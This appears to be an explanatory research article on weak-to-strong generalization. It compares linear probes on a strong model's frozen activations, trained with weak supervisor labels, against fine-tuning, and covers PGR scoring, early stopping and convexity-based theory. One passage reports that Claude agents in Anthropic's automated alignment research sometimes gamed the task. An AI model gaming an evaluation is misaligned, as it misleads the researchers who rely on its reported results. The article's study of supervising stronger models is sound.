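# Linear probes on a strong model's frozen activations, trained with weak labels

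## The experiment and how it is scored

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large pretrained model, trained only on the answers of a smaller, less accurate model, becomes more accurate than the smaller model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and designed the experiment that later work builds on. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check. They had no such system to test, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the supervised system.

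In the main form of the experiment, the large model's weights change as it trains on the small model's answers. A simpler version keeps those weights fixed. The researcher runs each input through the large model, records its internal activations, and trains a linear classifier on them, using the small model's answers as labels. If this classifier also beats the small model, at least part of the gain doesn't require changing the large model. Comparing the two versions can help settle how big that part is and where the rest comes from.

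### The weak-to-strong setup

The experiment needs tasks with known answers, so Burns and colleagues took 22 public language datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar topics. They turned each into yes-or-no questions and balanced the two classes, so guessing scores 50%. They also tested chess puzzles and preference data used for ChatGPT, but their comparison of probing with fine-tuning uses the language tasks.

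They split each dataset in half. On the first half, they fine-tuned a small pretrained model with the true answers. Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on examples of a particular task and updates its internal weights. They ran this model, the weak supervisor, on the second half and kept its predictions as weak labels. They then trained a much larger pretrained model, the strong model, on the second half with the weak labels, and used true labels only to test it. They also trained another copy of the strong model on true labels, and its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

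The split matters because a model's predictions on its own training examples tend to be close to the true labels, which would hide the supervisor's weakness. For the same reason, Burns and colleagues kept questions that shared a premise in the same half.

The fine-tuned students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing of model sizes, even though the training loss rewards agreement with the supervisor, mistakes included. With unlimited data, a student that fit the weak labels perfectly would reproduce the supervisor exactly. On the language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap between their supervisor's performance and their own ceiling. Even with very weak supervisors, they closed more than a fifth of it.

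### Frozen activations and linear probes

A neural network computes its output through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, to the next. A language model produces one vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word) at every layer. In a model with several billion parameters, each vector has a few thousand entries. Frozen activations are vectors computed with the model's weights held fixed, so the same input always gives the same vector, even after classifiers are trained on these vectors.

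A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes such a vector as its only input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method as a way of inspecting image networks, and likened probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. For a task with two classes their classifier reduces to logistic regression:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

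Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector for the input $x$, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a single number, and $p(x)$ is the predicted probability of "yes". The weights $w$ define one direction in activation space. The prediction depends only on how far $h(x)$ lies along that direction, and it switches from "no" to "yes" at a threshold that $b$ sets.

Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over $n$ training examples:

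$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,q_i \log p(x_i) + (1-q_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

The label $q_i$ for example $i$ is the true answer, 0 or 1, in a ground-truth probe and the weak supervisor's prediction in a weak-label probe. The rest of the formula is the same for both.

This loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Alain and Bengio valued this because it let them speak of the best linear readout of a layer without worrying about the luck of the training run. With weak labels, the readout that minimizes the loss is the one that best imitates the weak supervisor. It may not be the most accurate one, so the details of fitting start to matter. For example, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, repeated a vision experiment in which Burns and colleagues had used AlexNet,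 an early image classifier, to label images for probes on frozen DINO models, which learn from images without labels. With a different loss and a mixture of 100 logistic heads in place of the single probe, their student on the larger DINO model was more accurate than Burns and colleagues' student.

### The procedure, step by step

The experiment needs four sets of data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that works on open models, lists them explicitly in its replication, which used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the weak supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the strong model. The supervisor trains on the first set, which has true labels, and then labels the second, on which the student trains. The third set also has weak labels and is used to decide when to stop training the student. The fourth has true labels and is used only for the final score.

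The weak supervisor is either a fine-tuned small model, as in EleutherAI's experiments, or a linear probe on a frozen small model's activations, as in the probing experiments on language by Burns and colleagues. Probing and fine-tuning results may therefore come from students trained on different weak labels, and comparing the two methods is fair only if both students learned from the same labels.

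The experimenter must also choose which activation vector to give the probe. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), which tracks probe accuracy during pretraining, uses the vector at the last token. This is the usual choice for models that process text from left to right, because only the last position can draw on the whole input. The paper fits a probe at every layer, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, but mainly reports results for the final layer. Burns and colleagues also used the final activations, just before the unembedding layer that turns them into predictions of the next token. EleutherAI used layer 16 of 32, after finding that middle layers did slightly better than early or late ones. A low probe score therefore applies only to the layer tested, and another layer might give a higher score.

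Weak labels can be soft or hard. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on one question and 0.95 on another, the soft labels are 0.55 and 0.95, while the hard label is 1 in both cases. The loss for a soft-labelled example is lowest when the probe's probability equals the supervisor's, so a label near 0.5 pushes the probe less strongly towards either answer. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language tasks in their main experiments, and hard labels in some controlled probing experiments on SciQ, a set of science questions.

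Burns and colleagues then trained the probe with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for up to 200 passes over the data, with no penalty on the size of $w$. EleutherAI added an L2 penalty, which grows with the squared length of $w$ and favours directions along which the activations vary strongly.

Deciding when to stop is harder here than in ordinary training, because a student can overfit without memorising a single example, by learning the supervisor's systematic errors. Burns and colleagues saw this when fine-tuning on their preference data. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, test accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the model had gone through the data once. Theoretical work shows similar behaviour in much simpler systems. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied a small nonlinear network trained by a linear supervisor.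 With plentiful data, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but training it until it fitted every weak label brought its error back near the supervisor's. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, get a related result for linear regression with training run to the end. The student outperforms the supervisor only with an intermediate number of weak labels, because with too many it inherits the supervisor's noise.

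Researchers therefore stop training early, at the point where the student agrees best with weak labels it did not train on. This guards against memorising individual examples, but much less against systematic errors, because the held-out weak labels contain the same errors and a student that has learned them will still score well.

Stopping training when accuracy on true labels peaks would give better results, but it would be cheating, because the experiment simulates a situation in which nobody has true labels for the task. The advantage is large enough to distort conclusions. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the language tasks, stopping by true labels raised the recovered share of the gap by about 10 percentage points over stopping by weak labels, and by about 15 over no early stopping. True labels can also influence results less directly, when a researcher tries many methods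 and keeps whichever tests best. Burns and colleagues acknowledge having checked results against true labels many times during development, and they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks as a safeguard.

### Five conditions

Most of the evidence on probing versus fine-tuning comes from comparing five ways of training the same strong model. Burns and colleagues plotted the results for all five, averaged over some of their language tasks. Fine-tuning on ground-truth labels scored 82%, and the probe trained on ground-truth labels scored ten points lower.

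| Condition | Strong model's weights | Labels for the strong model | Labels for the final readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-label probe | frozen | none | weak |
| Ground-truth probe | frozen | none | true |
| Weak-label fine-tuning | updated | weak | weak |
| Ground-truth fine-tuning | updated | true | true |
| Weak-label fine-tuning, then a ground-truth probe | updated, then frozen | weak | true |

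EleutherAI fine-tunes with LoRA, which learns a small correction to the weight matrices instead of updating every weight. LoRA still changes the internal activations, so it counts as fine-tuning here.

The weak-label probe's improvement over the weak supervisor is the gain available without changing the pretrained features. The ground-truth probe uses the same features and the same type of readout, so the gap between the two probes is the performance lost to errors in the weak labels. The ground-truth probe and the model finetuned on ground truth both train on perfect labels, so the gap between them is what changing the weights adds beyond a linear readout of that layer.

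The comparison people tend to make first, between a probe and a fine-tuned model that are both trained on weak labels, is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning can improve the features, but it also gives the student far more freedom to fit the supervisor's mistakes. These effects push accuracy in opposite directions, so the difference in accuracy could be small even if both effects are large.

The combined condition separates the effect of weak-label fine-tuning on the model's features from its effect on the last layer. It fine-tunes the model on weak labels, freezes it, and then fits a new probe with true labels. Only the features differ between this condition and a ground-truth probe on the original model, so any improvement must come from how fine-tuning changed the features, despite the errors in the weak labels. Plain weak-label fine-tuning produces the same features but trains the last layer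 on weak labels, so comparing it with the combined condition shows how much accuracy is lost in that layer. Because the combined condition needs true labels, it is a diagnostic and could not be used to supervise a model whose answers nobody can check.

### Performance gap recovered

Raw accuracy is awkward to compare across tasks, since one dataset may leave thirty points between supervisor and ceiling and another only three. Burns and colleagues therefore report the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

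$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

A student that reaches its ceiling scores 1. One that copies its supervisor exactly, including the errors, scores 0, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score.

Suppose the weak supervisor is right on 60% of test questions, a weak-label probe on 66% and a ground-truth probe on 72%. The probe's PGR is 6/12, or 0.5. If weak-label fine-tuning reaches 70% and ground-truth fine-tuning 80%, fine-tuning's PGR is 10/20, also 0.5, although the fine-tuned student gained four points more than the probe. The scores match because PGR compares each method's gain from weak labels with the same method's gain from ground-truth labels, and the probe's gains are proportionally smaller in both cases. The share of fine-tuning's gain that the probe captures is the ratio of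 their weak-label gains, here 6/10, or 0.6.

PGR also becomes unstable when its denominator is small. EleutherAI dropped four datasets on which the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect. It also computed PGR from ROC AUC (the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one), whereas Burns and colleagues used accuracy, so the two sets of figures are not interchangeable.

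PGR is still the usual measure. In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a PGR of 0.23 for methods that two Anthropic staff members had refined over seven days, and 0.97 for methods that Claude agents then developed on the same pair of small open models. Anthropic has since offered its test environment to other researchers, warning that the agents sometimes gamed the task in ways its staff had not anticipated.

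### Why researchers freeze the model

The practical reason to use probes is that they take less compute than fine-tuning. The strong model processes each input only once, and its activations are saved to disk. Training a probe on them then means fitting a few thousand numbers instead of billions. Burns and colleagues used probing to test ideas quickly, and two of their methods for improving weak-to-strong training first showed promise there. They found that fine-tuning gave better results but that the trends in probing looked similar.

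Freezing the model also makes the results easier to interpret. No gradient flows from the probe back into the network, so the weak labels cannot have created the features that the probe uses. But the probe has its own parameters, and Alain and Bengio warn that it can overfit if given too many features, which makes its score meaningless. They therefore reduce the number of features in large models.

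The frozen version is also the one that theory handles best. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a student that trains only a last linear layer on a fixed representation. The average of two such layers is again a linear layer, which makes the set of possible students convex. Fitting the weak labels with squared loss then amounts to finding the point of that set nearest to the supervisor. If the true function also lies in the set, geometry guarantees that

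$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit},$$

where the misfit is the average squared difference between student and supervisor. The less closely the student can match its supervisor, the more it improves on it. Averaging the outputs of two fully fine-tuned networks does not in general give a function that the same network could compute, so the argument does not carry over to them. Even for probes the condition on the true function is demanding, and a ground-truth probe ten points short of ground-truth fine-tuning suggests that real language tasks often fail to meet it exactly.

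*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) relies on another simplification. When the student is a ridge regression head on frozen features, it is a linear function of its training labels, so training on the average of two supervisors' labels gives the average of the two students that each supervisor would have produced alone. This makes it possible to trace each component of a supervisor's error through training and see whether the student inherits it or filters it out. Nonlinear fine-tuning breaks this property. Strictly speaking, the logistic probes in the language experiments and any stopping rule that depends on the labels also break it, so the theory describes a setup that is close to the experiment's but not identical.

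Such simplifications can give very sharp results. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses networks whose inner layer is random and fixed, and finds that under suitable conditions the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's. Some of this work also aims to cover fine-tuning. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) treats fine-tuning as another linear model, with features derived from the network's gradients, and proves that a student can generalise well even from labels that look almost like random guesses. This treatment suits fine-tuning that barely changes the weights, but it leaves out feature learning, in which training changes the directions that the inner layers represent. Most earlier theory had the same limit, which is why Oh and colleagues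 studied a nonlinear student.

The weak-to-strong gain includes a part that a probe captures and a part that appears only with fine-tuning, and the gain as a whole has three possible explanations. The first is that pretraining has already put the competence into the strong model's features, so the weak labels only have to indicate which part of it the task needs. The second is that fine-tuning plays the larger role by changing the features themselves. The third is that most of the gain comes from removing label errors that the student cannot easily reproduce.

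## The case that the competence is already in the frozen features

Burns and colleagues expected weak-to-strong generalization to be possible because pretraining should already have given the strong model the competence a task needs. They argued that a model that can write complicated code should also represent whether the code follows the user's instructions. The supervisor then only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows".

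Suppose that correct and incorrect answers are separated along some direction in activation space. Labels from a supervisor that is right 60% of the time still correlate with this direction, so a linear probe trained on enough of them can find it. The probe can then correctly classify even questions that the supervisor got wrong, because its output depends only on the activations. This works as long as the supervisor's mistakes don't follow some other direction that the probe could fit instead.

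In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) describe weak-to-strong training as bringing out latent knowledge instead of adding new abilities, and they point out that elicitation works even when the strong model's representations stay fixed. In their mathematical model, however, pretraining supplies only a low-dimensional subspace that contains the direction the task needs, and training still has to change the network's weights to find that direction. So one can accept that the knowledge is latent and still doubt that a linear probe can read it. The case for frozen features needs the stronger claim that the competence is already in a form a linear classifier can use.

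Prompting experiments also offer some support. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples into the model's input without changing its weights. Burns and colleagues wrote five-example prompts for seven language tasks, using the weak supervisor's answers. Small students did poorly, but the largest ones matched or beat students fine-tuned in the ordinary way on weak labels. Five examples can hardly teach a model science or ethics, so most of the competence must have come from pretraining. But Burns and colleagues suspect that prompting benefits especially from questions that resemble the pretraining data. Prompting also uses the whole network's computation, so its success doesn't show that a linear probe would find the answer in one layer.

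The view can also become circular. Burns and colleagues call a task salient when the strong model represents it prominently, and they expect salient tasks to be easy to elicit. Their fine-tuned students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on the ChatGPT preference data, far less than on the language tasks. Low salience doesn't explain this poor result if the result is the only evidence that salience is low. Burns and colleagues list how to define salience well as an open question. One independent measure of salience is the accuracy of a ground-truth probe, which *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tracks.

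### Two experiments that use only probes

The cleanest test of this view uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs where the task is to name the main object in each one. Burns and colleagues ran AlexNet on ImageNet's validation set and used its predictions as weak labels. They then trained linear probes on the frozen activations of two DINO models, one based on a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and the other on a vision transformer (ViT-B/8). They trained the probes on 40,000 images and tested them on the other 10,000.

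| Strong model | AlexNet's accuracy | Weak-label probe | Ground-truth probe | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both probes beat AlexNet, which establishes the basic claim that a student can outperform its supervisor with pretrained features alone.

The figures fit less well with the idea that weak labels need only indicate the task. If that were enough, both probes should have come close to the accuracy they could reach with true labels. The ResNet-50 probe fell 3.0 points short and the ViT-B/8 probe 10.7 points short. Better features raised accuracy with weak labels, but they raised accuracy with true labels by much more. AlexNet's mistakes eliminated more than half of the gain that the ViT-B/8 features made possible.

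The experiment matters because the language tasks have a weakness that Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. They think it highly likely that their models' pretraining data contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, so a student that outperforms its supervisor on SciQ may be using question-and-answer pairs much like ones it was trained on. If a future model's abilities exceed those of people, its pretraining data will contain no such pairs for those abilities, which could make them harder to elicit.

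DINO models avoid this problem because they learn without class labels. The features that distinguish kinds of objects in their activations come from the images, and the probe learns which categories to use only from AlexNet's predictions. These models also don't take instructions, so no one could have obtained the answers by prompting. Burns and colleagues therefore present the result as a proof of concept that weak labels can draw out abilities that pretraining produced only indirectly.

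However, they didn't fine-tune the DINO models on AlexNet's labels, so the results show that probing produces a gain, but not how much larger the gain would have been if the weights had been free to change.

In the other experiment, on the language tasks, Burns and colleagues froze both the small and the large models. They trained linear classifiers on the small models with true labels, then used those classifiers' predictions to train linear classifiers on the large ones. They repeated this for many pairs of model sizes and plotted test accuracy against the student's size for each task. They found the trends in these curves similar to those of fine-tuning.

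This similarity is weaker evidence than it may seem. Because the probes and the fine-tuned students learned from different supervisors, the difference in their accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning the student. The two curves can also rise together for different reasons. Larger models might start with better features, and they might also improve their features more when fine-tuned. The results do show that the gain on language tasks, like the gain on images, can occur without changing the strong model's weights.

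### Why a linear readout can beat its labels

It is still odd that a classifier trained to imitate a supervisor can outperform it. Charikar and colleagues explain this geometrically. They show that the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, because the student cannot copy everything in its labels.

Let $f^*$ be the true function and $w$ the weak supervisor's function. Let $V$ be the set of functions that the student can produce by putting an allowed readout on its frozen features, and let $s$ be the function in $V$ closest to $w$. Training on weak labels with squared loss and unlimited data finds $s$. Write $\|f-g\|^2$ for the average squared difference between two functions over all inputs, and $\langle f,g\rangle$ for the average of their product. Expanding the square gives

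$$\|f^*-w\|^2=\|f^*-s\|^2+\|s-w\|^2+2\,\langle f^*-s,\;s-w\rangle$$

The left side is the supervisor's error, and the right side contains the student's error, the misfit and a cross term. If the cross term is never negative, the inequality follows.

To see why it can't be negative, move a small step from $s$ towards the truth, to $s+t(f^*-s)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. If $f^*$ belongs to $V$ and $V$ is convex, this new point also belongs to $V$. No point of $V$ is closer to $w$ than $s$, so the step cannot reduce the distance to $w$, which means that

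$$t^2\,\|f^*-s\|^2+2t\,\langle f^*-s,\;s-w\rangle\;\ge\;0$$

Dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero removes the first term and leaves the cross term, which must therefore be zero or positive.

Suppose, for example, that a task has two inputs whose true outputs are 1 and 0, so the target is the point $(1,0)$. The supervisor outputs 0.8 and 0.6, so the weak labels are the point $(0.8,\,0.6)$. The strong model has one frozen feature, which equals 1 on the first input and 0 on the second, and the readout can only multiply it by a constant. The student's possible outputs therefore lie along the first axis.

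The nearest point on that axis to the weak labels is $(0.8,\,0)$. Summed over the two inputs, the supervisor's squared error is $0.2^2+0.6^2=0.40$ and the student's is $0.2^2=0.04$. The misfit is $0.6^2=0.36$, which equals the drop in error. The supervisor's mistake on the second input disappears because the student cannot reproduce it with its feature, while the mistake on the first input remains because the student can reproduce it.

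What the features leave out helps here as much as what they contain. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies the competence, since a representation that holds the truth and little else will filter out most errors. But it depends on the student being able to represent the truth. If the target is $(1,\,0.6)$ instead and everything else stays the same, the supervisor is right about the second input and its error is only 0.04. The student still predicts $(0.8,\,0)$, but its error is now 0.40. The misfit is still 0.36, but it is now the amount by which the student's error exceeds the supervisor's.

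Charikar and colleagues produced the same reversal in an experiment. They trained small networks on simulated tasks to obtain representations, using two layers for the weak model and eight for the strong one. They then fitted linear readouts to 100 new tasks. The gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. When the eight-layer network supervised the two-layer one instead, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost.

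Charikar and colleagues also saw the reversed pattern without a swap when they cut the data for learning representations from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The two-layer network then learned the better representation, and the larger student did worse than its small supervisor. They conclude that the model with the better representation should count as the strong one. This supports the frozen-feature view because it ties the gain to the features and not to size, but the evidence comes from networks with only 16 features.

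### What the guarantee requires

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for targets that the student can only approximate. If the best possible readout has squared error $\varepsilon$, the bound on the student's error grows by a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Another term accounts for the limited number of weak labels. It shrinks with the fourth root of that number, so halving the term takes sixteen times as many labels. The constants on both terms are unspecified, so the theorem cannot certify a gain for a particular model. The approximation term is unlikely to be negligible in practice, since even with true labels, the DINO probes misclassified about 36% of images on ResNet-50 and 25% on ViT-B/8.

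The extra terms matter in their tests on real data. They used MolBERT, a transformer pretrained on molecules, as the strong model and much smaller transformers as supervisors, and trained a linear layer on each to predict properties such as solubility. They report that misfit accurately characterises the gain. On Lipop, a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fats, misfit did help to identify the best student, since the student with the lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit also had the lowest true error. But that true error was 1.07, and the simple inequality would have limited it to 0.90. For all eight supervisors they list on this dataset, the average gain was smaller than the misfit, by 0.04 to 0.17.

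Most weak-to-strong experiments involve classification, where the squared-loss proof does not apply directly. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* extends the proof to cross-entropy, but with two changes to the usual method. One concerns the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and can change in value when the two are swapped. Ordinary training minimises the divergence from the weak labels to the student's predictions, but the proof needs the divergence from the student's predictions to the weak labels.

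The theorem also requires a convex set of students, which logistic probes don't provide, because the average of two logistic probes that read different directions is generally not a logistic probe. The paper therefore uses a mixture of logistic heads, and its guarantee has an error term that vanishes as the number of heads grows. The theorem also doesn't cover the single logistic probes that Burns and colleagues trained in the ordinary way on language tasks. Finally, the guarantee concerns cross-entropy on the true labels, which can improve without changing how many questions the student gets right.

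With fewer assumptions, one can prove much less. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show for classification that

$$\big|\,\text{student's error}-\text{supervisor's error}\,\big|\;\le\; C\sqrt{\text{disagreement}}$$

where both errors and the disagreement between student and supervisor are KL divergences and $C$ is a constant. The bound assumes nothing about how good the strong model's features are, and it holds in both directions. A student that agrees completely with its supervisor can't improve on it, so training that pushes disagreement too low will wipe out the gain. A student that disagrees may be better or worse. To recover the stronger result that error falls by at least the disagreement, Yao and colleagues move to a regression setting and add an assumption about the models' confidence.

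Burns and colleagues took a mid-sized model's activations for SciQ questions and trained each supervisor on only the first $k$ entries of the vectors, using 10,000 examples. They then trained student probes on all the entries, using the supervisors' hard labels for another 13,000 questions. A student could copy its supervisor exactly by giving the remaining entries a weight of zero. The students improved little on their supervisors and agreed with them considerably more often than the supervisors were right. When the labels were equally accurate but their errors were random, the same kind of probe improved on them a great deal.

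In this case the full vectors contained everything the supervisors had used and more, but the extra information brought little benefit. So competence in the features does not guarantee a gain. The weak labels fit the supervisor's own answers at least as well as they fit the truth, and if the probe can express both, it gets a lower loss by reproducing the supervisor's answers. The frozen-feature view therefore also has to assume that real supervisors' mistakes are harder to read from the strong model's activations than the correct answers are. Burns and colleagues expect this assumption to become less safe with more capable models, which will probably have prominent representations of how people behave, including how they judge.

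### Which errors the student inherits

Charikar and colleagues place no conditions on the supervisor, so their theorem says nothing about which supervisors make errors that the student will drop. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, answer this by comparing the features of both models. In their analysis, supervisor and student are both linear readouts on fixed features, trained with squared loss and an L2 penalty. They ask how far the student's predictions differ from those it would have made after training on true labels, and call the average squared difference the prediction gap. Their main theorem is

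$$\text{prediction gap}=\Big\|\,P_s\,(I-P_w)\,\frac{y}{\sqrt{n}}\,\Big\|^2\pm o(1)$$

with

$$P_w=\tfrac1n K_w\Big(\tfrac1n K_w+(\beta_w+\gamma_w)I\Big)^{-1},\qquad P_s=\tfrac1n K_s\Big(\tfrac1n K_s+(\beta_s+\gamma_s)I\Big)^{-1}$$

The student trains on $n$ examples, $y$ is the list of their true labels, and $I$ is the $n\times n$ identity matrix. The subscripts $w$ and $s$ stand for the weak and the strong model. $K_w$ and $K_s$ are $n\times n$ matrices that measure the similarity of each pair of examples in a model's main features. The entry for examples $i$ and $j$ is the inner product of their feature vectors. The main features are the directions of activation space that we can estimate reliably from a sample of this size. $\beta_w$ and $\beta_s$ are the strengths of the L2 penalties, and $\gamma_w$ and $\gamma_s$ are the extra smoothing from the remaining, noise-like directions. The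 double bars denote the length of a vector, and $o(1)$ is an error that shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows.

Each matrix $P$ filters lists of $n$ outputs, keeping patterns that the model's main features can easily produce and suppressing the rest. It multiplies a pattern of strength $\lambda$ in $K/n$ by $\lambda/(\lambda+\beta+\gamma)$, which is close to 1 for strong patterns and close to 0 for faint ones.

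The formula, read from right to left, starts with the true labels. Multiplying them by $I-P_w$ removes everything the weak model's main features can express, which leaves the supervisor's errors. Multiplying by $P_s$ then keeps the part of those errors that the strong model's main features can express, and the student inherits only that part. In the two-input example, the supervisor's errors were 0.2 and 0.6 in size, and the student's single feature could express only the 0.2 error.

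The theorem measures how far the student falls short of its own ceiling, not its error on the task. Useless features could express nothing in the labels, so the gap would be zero, but the ceiling would be useless too. The formula also suggests why better features can leave a student further below its ceiling: they can express more of what the supervisor missed, and the weak labels don't contain that information. The DINO results look consistent with this, since ViT-B/8 has higher accuracy than ResNet-50 but lower PGR. However, those results come from classification, and the theorem covers only squared loss.

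Xue and colleagues work through a toy case in which one can follow the whole calculation. The true label $y$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The strong model has one useful feature, equal to $y$. The weak model's only useful feature is a mixture of $y$ and independent noise $\zeta$, which also has variance 1:

$$q=\sqrt{0.6}\;y+\sqrt{0.4}\;\zeta$$

All the other features in both models are high-dimensional noise. The supervisor's best prediction of $y$ from $q$ is $\sqrt{0.6}\,q$, or about $0.6y+0.49\zeta$. Its error is about $-0.4y+0.49\zeta$, with mean square $0.16+0.24=0.40$. The student fits these predictions with its feature $y$ and learns to output $0.6y$, because $\zeta$ is uncorrelated with $y$. Its error is therefore $-0.4y$, with mean square 0.16.

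Here too the fall in error, 0.24, equals the misfit on new inputs, but there is almost no misfit on the training examples. The student has so many noise features that it can use them to match nearly every weak label, including the contribution of $\zeta$. These adjustments have almost no effect on new inputs, where the noise takes other values. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. So a weak-label probe that fits its training labels almost perfectly may still avoid many of its supervisor's errors on new inputs.

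The student's improvement in the toy case also depends heavily on the measure. Suppose the task were only to predict whether $y$ is positive or negative. The student's output $0.6y$ always has the right sign, so its accuracy would be close to 100%, while the supervisor would be right about 78% of the time. The student would then remove nearly all of the supervisor's error as measured by accuracy, compared with 60% as measured by squared error.

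The theorem requires that each model's activations divide into main features, which the sample estimates well, and a remainder that is either very small or looks like noise of equal strength in every direction. Xue and colleagues show that several standard statistical models meet this condition, but real activations may have many directions that fit neither description. For instance, a feature that marks a rare kind of question might vary too little to count as a main feature, and the theory then predicts that what the probe learns from it won't matter at test time. The theorem also requires the supervisor to be a linear readout on fixed features, so it doesn't cover the fine-tuned supervisors in most language experiments.

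To test the idea on real models, Xue and colleagues computed the largest factor by which $P_s(I-P_w)$ can stretch any list of labels. This factor can be computed without labels and bounds the prediction gap up to a constant. In each of three experiments, they kept the strong model fixed, varied the supervisor, and checked whether the factor predicted the student's test error.

| Strong model | Supervisors | Tasks | Part of the strong model that they trained |
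|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | three molecular properties | linear readout |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | two ethics datasets | linear readout |
| Qwen-7B, a language model | 28 smaller language models | science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | all weights |

The overlap measure correlated strongly with student performance in all three experiments, and it was a better predictor than model size. In the molecular experiment, some small supervisors with longer pretraining produced better students than larger ones did. In the Qwen experiment, activation dimension predicted little among supervisors with up to 8,000 dimensions, but the overlap measure still predicted student performance.

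The readout experiments match the theory's setting fairly closely, except that the ethics tasks use classification. The Qwen experiment falls well outside it, because fine-tuning changes the features that the formula treats as fixed. For that experiment, Xue and colleagues used activations from the original pretrained models. They found that last-layer activations predicted results less well, so they combined activations from across the layers and kept the entries that varied most. They call this a simple heuristic. In every experiment, the measure has four adjustable settings.

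Like Wu and Sahai, they treat fine-tuning as a linear fit to gradient features, which is part of their justification for the linear analysis. If that is right, fine-tuning, like a probe, uses features fixed by pretraining, but it draws on a far larger set than the activations available to a probe. The Qwen result is at least some evidence that pretrained features influence which supervisors work well, even when every weight can change. But each experiment has only one strong model, so the correlation can be used to rank supervisors but not students. The same correlation could appear if fine-tuning left Qwen's features largely unchanged or if it improved them by a similar amount under every supervisor.

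## The case that fine-tuning on weak labels changes the features

The Qwen results leave open whether fine-tuning changed the model's features. The second explanation of the weak-to-strong gain is that fine-tuning does change them, and that the change matters a great deal. On this view, a linear classifier can use only some of the information about a task in the frozen activations, and fine-tuning on weak labels makes more of it usable, even though some of the labels are wrong.

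It may seem odd that wrong labels could improve anything inside the network. Training a probe moves only the readout weights $w$, while fine-tuning also moves the weights $W$ of the inner layers, which produce the activation vector $h(x)$. One small gradient step of size $\eta$ on $n$ examples moves the activations of any input $x$ by approximately

$$\Delta h(x)\;\approx\;\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i-p_i)\,J(x)\,J(x_i)^{\top}w$$

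where $q_i$ is the weak label of example $i$, $p_i$ is the model's current prediction for it, and $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h(x)$ with respect to $W$. The product $J(x)J(x_i)^{\top}$ tends to be large when the network processes the two inputs in similar ways, so each example pulls on the activations of examples like it. If the supervisor labels nineteen of twenty similar film reviews correctly, the nineteen also pull the twentieth towards the correct side, against its own wrong label. If the supervisor gets most of the twenty wrong, they all move the wrong way. Only an experiment can tell which effect is larger on real tasks.

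### The five-condition comparison

Burns and colleagues ran this experiment on some of their language tasks when they compared the five conditions. They did not give accuracies for the two plain weak-label conditions, only that both did worse than their ground-truth counterparts and that weak-label fine-tuning scored noticeably below the combined condition.

| Condition | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
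| Weak-label probe | below 72% (value not printed) |
| Ground-truth probe | 72% |
| Weak-label fine-tuning | below 78% (value not printed) |
| Weak-label fine-tuning, then a ground-truth probe | 78% |
| Ground-truth fine-tuning | 82% |

Ground-truth fine-tuning beats the ground-truth probe by ten points, which indicates that the pretrained model's final activations don't represent most of these tasks in a fully linear way. Fine-tuning on weak labels and then fitting a ground-truth probe closes six of those ten points, and this gain comes from the changed features. The probe's error rate falls from 28% to 22%, so about a fifth of its mistakes disappear after the model trains on weak labels, even though those labels contain errors.

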